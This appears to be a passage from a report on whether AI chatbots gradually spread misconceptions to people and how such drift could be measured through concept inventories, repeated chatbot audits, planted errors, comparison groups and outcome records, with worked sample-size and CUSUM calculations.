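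These studies support part of the worry, because they show that a trait of AI systems can reach a large population within two years and that people can pick it up without noticing. But "mug" is as good a word as "cup", so the participants had no reason to resist it, and no teacher or textbook would correct them. False beliefs may spread less easily, since they can conflict with what people already know. They may also be harder to get rid of once they have spread, because people usually don't know they have a misconception, whereas anyone can hear the word "delve" and decide to avoid it.

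### School test scores

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the best-known international measure of what students know, the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), for 15-year-olds. The 2025 round tested about 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies. It was the first since generative AI became widely used (The Star, *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns*, 2026).

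The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that average science scores across 35 OECD countries were the same in 2025 as in 2022. Science is the PISA subject most closely related to misconceptions about how things work. Over the same period, average reading scores fell by 14 points and mathematics scores by 9, where about 20 points correspond to a year of schooling.

AI may have contributed to the declines in reading and mathematics, but both began before chatbots. Reading scores peaked around 2012, and mathematics scores fell especially sharply after 2018. The latest results also have several other possible explanations. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that students in 2025 spent 11% less time on homework than in 2022 and received less support from their families. These students were also about ten when schools closed during the Covid-19 pandemic. PISA reflects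 everything students have learned up to age 15, as the OECD's *Multidimensional student learning in PISA 2025* notes, so a difference between two rounds can't be attributed to any one cause.

*Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* (Hong, 2026) reports that 86% of students in OECD countries had used chatbots for at least one of the schoolwork purposes in the survey, and that about one in five used them almost every day. The OECD also compared students who use AI with those who don't. Students who used AI for particular tasks, such as summarising texts or drafting assignments, scored about 20 points lower in science than those who didn't, according to Estonian World's *Estonia remains among the world's best education systems in PISA 2025*. But students who used AI about once a week to help them learn did about as well as non-users.

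Most of the 20-point gap probably doesn't come from AI. If chatbots had lowered even half of all students' scores by 20 points, the average science score would have fallen by 10 points after 2022, unless something else had offset the drop. Since the average didn't change, it's more likely that students who were already struggling used chatbots more for these tasks. The OECD warns that the relationship may reflect who adopts AI and how they use it.

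The share of students who are "hasty" readers, meaning they read quickly but inaccurately, nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025 to 9%, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. These students would presumably miss more of the flaws in an AI explanation. But AI may not have caused the increase, since the period began four years before ChatGPT was released.

The steady science score makes a large, general decline in understanding unlikely among these students, but it can't rule out the spread of a particular misconception. For example, if 5% more students came to believe that heat is a substance while 5% more learned that plants are alive, and each idea affected one question, the average score would stay the same. To detect such a change, researchers would need a concept inventory, licensing exam or national survey of science knowledge that has asked the same questions since before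 2022 and kept the individual answers.

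## How slow drift could be detected

Most exams measure students' answers against what experts agree on. This works only if the experts did not all get their view from the same source. Suppose a lecturer, an examiner and a textbook editor each ask a chatbot to check the definition of a p-value, and it gives all three the same wrong definition. The lecture, the answer key and the textbook will all contain the error, and students who repeat it will get full marks, so exam results could improve while the misconception spreads.

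Asking several chatbots would not help much, because different companies' models often make the same errors. Anyone who monitors drift therefore needs a way to check each answer that does not depend on what people or models believe. To check an explanation of p-values, for example, a programmer can simulate trials of 1,000 treatments, some of them useless, and count how many of the results with a p-value near 0.03 came from the useless ones. Some questions, such as why Rome fell, have no such check. A survey might show that more people now favour one explanation, but it could not establish that more people are wrong.

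Researchers could adapt five existing methods to detect slow drift: repeated tests of people, regular audits of chatbots, planted errors, comparison groups and records of outcomes.

### Testing people without AI

The best-known concept inventory is the Force Concept Inventory, which David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published in 1992. It has 30 questions about force and motion. *The Benefits and Challenges of a Quantum Computing Concept Inventory* (2025) notes that none of them requires mathematics. One question shows five possible paths for a ball fired from the top of a cliff. Students who think that the largest force alone determines how an object moves tend to pick a popular wrong path.

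Chrysostomou, Cornell and Naylor (2023), in *A three-year comparative study of dominant misconceptions among first-year physics students*, used the inventory in roughly the way a monitor would. They gave it to new students at the University of Johannesburg in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and calculated for each question

(share choosing the most common wrong answer) / (share choosing any wrong answer).

If 40% of students answer a question correctly, 45% choose one wrong option and 15% choose the others, that one option accounts for 45/60, or 75%, of the wrong answers. If the wrong answers were spread evenly over four options, each would account for 25%. The table shows the share for the most common wrong option, averaged across the test.

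| Year | Students | Correct answers | Share of wrong answers that went to the most common one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 130 | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| 2021 | 352 | 30.9% | 49.4% |
| 2022 | 323 | 30.1% | 50.6% |

The share of correct answers did not differ significantly between years, but the concentration of wrong answers did, so anyone who looked only at the scores would have missed the difference. However, 2020 was also the only year in which students took the test on paper in a supervised room, and the pandemic interrupted the testing. Chrysostomou and colleagues suggest that disruption and anxiety could explain the result. A change in how a test is given can therefore look like a change in what students believe.

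If better teaching eliminated the scattered guesses but didn't correct the main misconception, the ratio would also rise, even though no more students held the misconception. To measure drift, a monitor should therefore track the share of all students who choose a particular wrong answer.

Long-running school assessments also repeat questions. PISA and TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, keep some questions secret and reuse them in later rounds so that scores from different years are comparable. Researchers could count how many students choose a particular wrong option in each round. These tests have large, supervised samples, but their designers chose the questions to measure school learning, so few will match the errors that chatbots make.

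University inventories are easier to change but harder to run consistently. *Strategies for Collecting Multi-Institutional Data in Discipline-Based Education Research* (2026) describes a project in which 26 of 31 instructors collected enough answers before and after their courses, but sent them in so many formats that the researchers struggled to combine the data. The paper recommends a central platform such as LASSO, which gives tests online and stores the answers.

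Turnout is also a problem. *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* advises giving such tests with little or no reward or penalty, so students have little reason to take part. In Johannesburg, 337 of the 854 students in five courses took the 2022 test. If keener students are more likely to volunteer in some years than in others, the results will change with who takes the test.

### Auditing the chatbots

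An audit would put the same questions to AI systems every month and record which misconception, if any, each answer contains. Marking answers only as right or wrong would miss a change from one misconception to another. If a chatbot stopped giving the 3% misreading of a p-value and began to say that a p-value measures the size of an effect, its score would stay the same, but its readers would learn a different error.

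Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues (2025) coded answers in this way in *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*. They tested five models on software security, read the poor answers and sorted the mistakes into 51 recurring misconceptions. One was that HTTPS protects against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run harmful code in visitors' browsers. HTTPS encrypts the connection to the site, but the harmful code arrives through that connection with the rest of the page. Many of the 51 resemble known student misconceptions, but others, such as a belief in types of attack that don't exist, are uncommon in people. Today's best models would probably produce a different and shorter list.

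An audit also has to separate real changes from chance, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently twice in a row. Ning (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, proposes asking each question several times before and after an update. If two runs on the same day disagree on 8% of questions, and runs a month apart disagree on 14%, the update accounts for about six points of the disagreement. Ning tested a system that searches a collection of documents before it answers. When the collection grew, the answers to 40 questions changed in meaning and stayed changed across repeated runs, but accuracy on 400 questions fell by only 1.5 points, so an auditor who checked only the overall score would have missed nearly all of these changes.

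Even the order of the questions can affect the answers. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), chatbots judged the same items repeatedly over 25 days. Their answers differed more from one day to the next than within a day, most likely because the researchers changed the order of the items daily.

An audit that uses only one wording for each question could also miss an error that many users see. Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that studies what people know about the world, has audited chatbots with 365 factual questions in 108 wordings each, or 39,420 prompts per model. In *Artificial Worldview Benchmark Methodology*, Zheng, Wollsén and Rosling give the example of a question about North America's share of the world's waste. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the correct answer, around 14%, in reply to one wording, but gave 42% when the prompt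 asked for text for a museum poster.

Auditors need to keep testing after a model passes, because a later version can be worse. *The Moving Target* (2026) found that accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, fell by an average of 3.1 points with each new generation of the open models tested.

The longest-running regular audit is probably by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. For its *AI False Claims Monitor*, NewsGuard tests each chatbot on ten false claims from the news, with three prompts per claim. One prompt asks about the claim neutrally, one assumes the claim is true, and one tries to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. Analysts record whether the chatbot refuted the claim, repeated it or gave no useful answer.

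NewsGuard's results vary too much to reveal slow changes. *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (NewsGuard, 2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time. In a report published that September, NewsGuard (2025) put the figure at 35%, compared with 18% a year earlier. The choice of claims may explain much of this variation, because NewsGuard tests claims that are spreading at the time. This suits a news monitor, but an audit for drift would have to keep most of its questions the same.

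Auditors may not know which chatbot the public is using. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* lists subscription level, location, language and earlier conversations among the factors that affect an answer. When the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested Gemini models through a service for developers, Google objected that some were out of date and that most people use AI differently. Google said it tested the same claims on its website and got answers that refuted them, but by then Full Fact had told the company about the errors.

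### Planting errors in ordinary work

To measure how well security staff notice weapons, airports use software that inserts X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reacts. The screener learns immediately that the threat was fake and then inspects the bag again without it. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the idea to a 1964 discussion of radar operators and factory inspectors.

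A hospital could do the same with AI explanations. It could add a subtle flaw to about 3% of the explanations its doctors read, record who reported the flaw, and correct it before anyone acted on it. This would measure how often doctors notice flaws (premise 2), not what they believe. But if doctors caught fewer planted flaws each year, the acquisition rate would probably be rising, and the hospital would know before a misconception had time to spread.

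The airport data suggest how many planted errors such a system would need. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. About 100 per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in screeners' scores reflected real differences between them. A doctor who read 20 explanations a day, 2.9% of them with planted errors, would need about 170 working days to see 100. To judge individual doctors fairly, a hospital would want a reliability of about 0.9. The standard formula for the reliability of longer tests gives the number required as

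100 × (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 390.

Researchers could monitor drift with far fewer errors per doctor, because they need only the group's average. A few errors for each of 1,000 doctors would be enough.

Planted errors are useful only if they resemble real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners judged 34% of the fake images to have a visible fault or show an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for threats added to bags. Even so, Buser and colleagues found that screeners' scores predicted how they did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. A hospital could make its planted errors more realistic by taking them from an audit of real chatbots instead of inventing them.

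The method also changes the behaviour it measures. Airports use fake threats partly to keep screeners alert when real ones are rare. Doctors who know about the planted errors would probably check more carefully too. This would help patients, but the hospital's figures would overstate how many errors doctors catch elsewhere.

### Comparison groups and outcomes

A rise in a misconception after AI arrives could have another cause, such as a new curriculum. A comparison group that gets AI later, or never, would help to separate AI's effect from other causes. Economists have studied earlier technologies this way. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared US colleges that got access to Facebook early with colleges that got it later, and concluded that Facebook had worsened students' mental health.

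Suppose one group of schools introduces an AI tutor two years before another. The share of pupils with a certain misconception rises from 20% to 26% in the first group and from 20% to 22% in the second. Both groups had the same curriculum, so the best estimate of the tutor's effect is 6 − 2 = 4 percentage points.

Groups without AI are becoming hard to find. Pupils whose school has no AI tutor can use a chatbot at home, and their teachers may prepare lessons with one. Comparing them with pupils who have a tutor would then show only the effect of extra use and would miss errors that had reached everybody. Some people who avoid AI also differ from users in other ways, so a ministry would learn more by using a lottery to decide which schools get access first than by letting schools choose.

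Records of outcomes could reveal drift without tests. Many countries have registries that record when a patient's artificial hip needs replacing. In 2010 DePuy recalled one of its hip implants after the registry for England and Wales showed that about one in eight patients with it had needed another operation within five years. Individual surgeons had seen too few of these patients to be sure of a pattern. Researchers could look for similar patterns in records of dosing mistakes or exploited security flaws.

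Outcomes provide a firm reference point, but they are a poor measure of belief. If more patients receive the wrong dose, the reason may be a misconception, a staff shortage or a badly designed form. Outcomes can also stay good while understanding gets worse, as when software automatically uses a secure method that the programmer doesn't understand. Harmless misconceptions, such as the usual wrong explanation of how wings produce lift, may cause no bad outcomes to count.

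### From an audit to a signature

The audit and the tests of people are much more informative together. Suppose auditors find that most chatbots say HTTPS protects against cross-site scripting. They add a question about this to a test that computer science students take unaided, with the chatbots' error as one of the wrong options, and publish their prediction that more students will choose it. If the share choosing it then rises over the next few years while the shares choosing the other wrong options stay level, that points to AI influence in a way that a general decline in scores would not.

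AI models also learn from people, so auditors should check whether students or chatbots started making the mistake first. If students did, the chatbots probably learned it from human writing. Auditors should also keep tracking the misconception after developers fix the error. If chatbots caused the rise in the number of people who hold it, that rise should slow or stop, although people who already hold the misconception may keep it for years.

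AI's influence is easiest to detect when it spreads errors that people seldom make on their own. *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System* (Kortemeyer, Babayeva et al., 2025) cites earlier studies in which AI struggled with physics tests in ways that were not typical of students. When AI makes the same mistakes as people, a rise in those mistakes is harder to attribute to AI, because a popular video or textbook could have caused it.

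Gapminder has published something close to both halves of such a system, a survey of people and a test of chatbots. Before today's chatbots existed, Gapminder (2017) asked people in 14 rich countries 12 factual questions with three options each. They got 2.2 right on average, compared with the 4 expected from guessing, and 15% got every question wrong. Guessing would produce 12 wrong answers only (2/3)¹² ≈ 0.8% of the time, so most of these people must have had systematic misconceptions. Gapminder's later *Artificial Worldview Benchmark* tests whether chatbots have the same misconceptions. According to *Factfulness, Inquiry & Global Ignorance*, a teaching guide from the school WAB, chatbots did far better than people in early 2025 but still had some misconceptions. Gapminder could look for drift by repeating the survey and checking whether people had moved towards the chatbots' remaining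 errors. However, the questions concern facts, not explanations, and some of the correct answers change over time.

### How many people, and how many years

Slow drift is hard to detect because surveys are noisy. Suppose the share of students who choose a certain wrong answer rises from 20% to 23%. Researchers who want an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, need a sample in each wave of

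(1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.23 × 0.77) / 0.03² ≈ 2,940 people.

The number 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.842 from the 80% chance. The middle term measures how much individual answers vary, and the last is the square of the rise. Because the rise is squared, detecting a small change takes a very large sample. A rise from 20% to 21% would take about 25,600 people per wave. Spiro's test of forecasters shows how easily a study can be too small.

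The formula works only if people's answers are independent, but students in the same class share a teacher. If classes have 30 students and the correlation between classmates' answers is 0.05, the sample must be 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45 times as large, or about 7,200 students. A comparison between two groups of schools also needs more people, because each of the four averages (two groups, before and after) has its own sampling error. To detect an extra rise of three points in one group, researchers would need about 5,700 people per group in each wave, even without clustering.

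Rare errors can be tracked with far fewer people. If the share rises from 1% to 4%, also a gain of three points, about 420 people per wave are enough. Errors peculiar to AI would therefore be good ones to track. The researchers would have to use open questions, though, because in a multiple-choice test some people would pick the rare error by guessing.

Researchers can also add up the evidence over several years instead of comparing two waves. The statistician E. S. Page proposed a method for this in 1954, the cumulative-sum chart, which factories use to notice when a machine slips out of adjustment. Each year, researchers take the amount by which the share exceeds its original level, subtract a small allowance for noise and add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero. In symbols, the new total is

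max(0, old total + (this year's share − original share) − allowance).

Suppose researchers test 3,000 people a year, and the true share rises from its original 20% by one percentage point a year. They set the allowance at 0.5 points and the alarm at a total of 3.

| Year | Share | Rise since the start | After the allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 22% | 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
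| 3 | 23% | 3 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The expected total passes 3 in the third year. Real results would vary around these values by about 0.7 points in each wave. The alarm would come by the second year about one time in six and by the third nearly nine times in ten. If nothing changed, a false alarm would occur less than once in a thousand waves.

Those figures assume that the researchers know the original share exactly. If they measure it in a single wave of 3,000 people, their figure has about a one in 40 chance of being at least 1.4 points too low. An error of 1.4 points would make every later wave seem to show a rise of that size, and the total would grow by 0.9 a year and pass 3 in the fourth year, even if nobody's beliefs had changed. It is therefore worth spending more on the first measurement than on later ones.

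Tracking many misconceptions at once also produces false alarms. With 200 questions and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, about ten will appear to have changed in every wave even if none has, and roughly five of those changes will look like rises. Researchers could lower the risk for each question to 0.05/200, but they would then need about 7,600 people per wave to detect the three-point rise. They would need fewer people if they used an audit to identify ten errors in advance and tested only those. With a 5% risk on each, they could expect one false alarm every two waves.

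### Leaks, cheating and lost baselines

Once test questions are public, developers may train AI models on them. Kortemeyer and colleagues could not rule this out for the physics inventories they gave GPT-4o. They thought it less likely for the obscure inventories, and answer keys usually appear in separate documents. A model that has learned the answer to one question may still explain the idea wrongly when a student words the question differently, so an audit with leaked questions would miss the error. Students can memorise leaked answers too. Monitors could keep some questions secret and gradually replace the public ones, giving old and new versions together at least once to compare their difficulty.

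People who secretly use AI during a test can either hide drift or imitate it. Suppose 30% of students hold a misconception and a quarter of all students copy their answers from a chatbot. If the chatbot is right, only 22.5% will give the wrong answer. If it makes the error itself, 47.5% will, which looks just like the drift researchers are trying to find. Hidden drift is probably the more common problem in physics, because GPT-4o outscored the average post-course undergraduate in every subject that Kortemeyer and colleagues tested except laboratory skills. The Johannesburg students of 2021 and 2022 took their inventory online wherever they liked. A repeat today would have to be in a supervised room, and the researchers would need to test some students in each setting to measure how much the setting itself affects the results.

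AI graders can share the errors they are supposed to find. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models and found that the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. A grader with an anchored answer key should avoid most of this problem. Gapminder's three AI graders only had to decide which of the listed options a chatbot had chosen, and two of them had to agree.

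Changing the grading method can also create a false trend. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *MisconceptDialogue*, scored the same 2,250 conversations between AI tutors and simulated students in different ways. Strict matching of the final answer gave a success rate of 42.1%, whereas an AI grader that also accepted other evidence of understanding gave 81.3%. Human graders largely agreed with the AI grader, but researchers who switched to it from strict matching between waves would still report a large improvement that never happened. To prevent this, researchers should save the original answers and grade old and new ones by the same method.

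The people who take the test may change as well. Suppose 10% of students who took physics at school hold a misconception, compared with 30% of those who didn't. If the two groups are equally large, the overall share is 20%. If students without school physics later make up 65% of those tested, the overall share rises to 23%, even though the rate within each group is the same. Researchers can correct for this by weighting every wave to the same mix of students, but only for characteristics they recorded from the start.

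Lost baselines are the hardest problem to fix, because nobody can now test a class of students who have never been able to use ChatGPT. Some older records would still work as baselines, including any exam papers that universities have kept. The Johannesburg students took their tests before ChatGPT's release, and there are three decades of other results for the Force Concept Inventory. If no test covered an error before 2022, monitors would miss any increase in that error that has already happened.

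### Who could run these instruments

| Instrument | Who could run it | Closest existing activity |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided concept inventories | Exam boards, licensing bodies, university departments | University courses that collect answers through platforms such as LASSO |
| Monthly audits | Fact-checkers, universities, public AI institutes | NewsGuard's quarterly audit |
| Planted errors | Hospitals, software companies, AI developers | Fake threats in airport baggage |
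| Comparison groups | Education ministries, large employers | Short experiments with and without AI |
| Outcome data | Medical registries, security agencies | Registries of artificial joints |

Several organisations audited chatbots in 2026. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January. NewsGuard tested 11 again in May, and Full Fact also ran a test that year. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes an audit of six chatbots with 2,100 questions about that day's news, in six regions and languages. These audits focus on claims or events in the news, so they provide little evidence about how chatbots explain p-values or encryption. None tests whether the public later makes the same mistakes, and no organisation appears to combine an audit of AI explanations with repeated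 tests of people.

AI developers have information that outside auditors lack, including which version answered which users and how often people ask about a topic. But they have an interest in good results. Developers could reasonably provide access to the versions the public uses, while an independent body chooses the questions and keeps them secret.

Exam boards could probably start tracking drift most cheaply, because they already test thousands of supervised students every year. A board would have to reuse a few secret questions from year to year, base the correct answers on measurements or proofs, and record which option each student chose as well as the mark.
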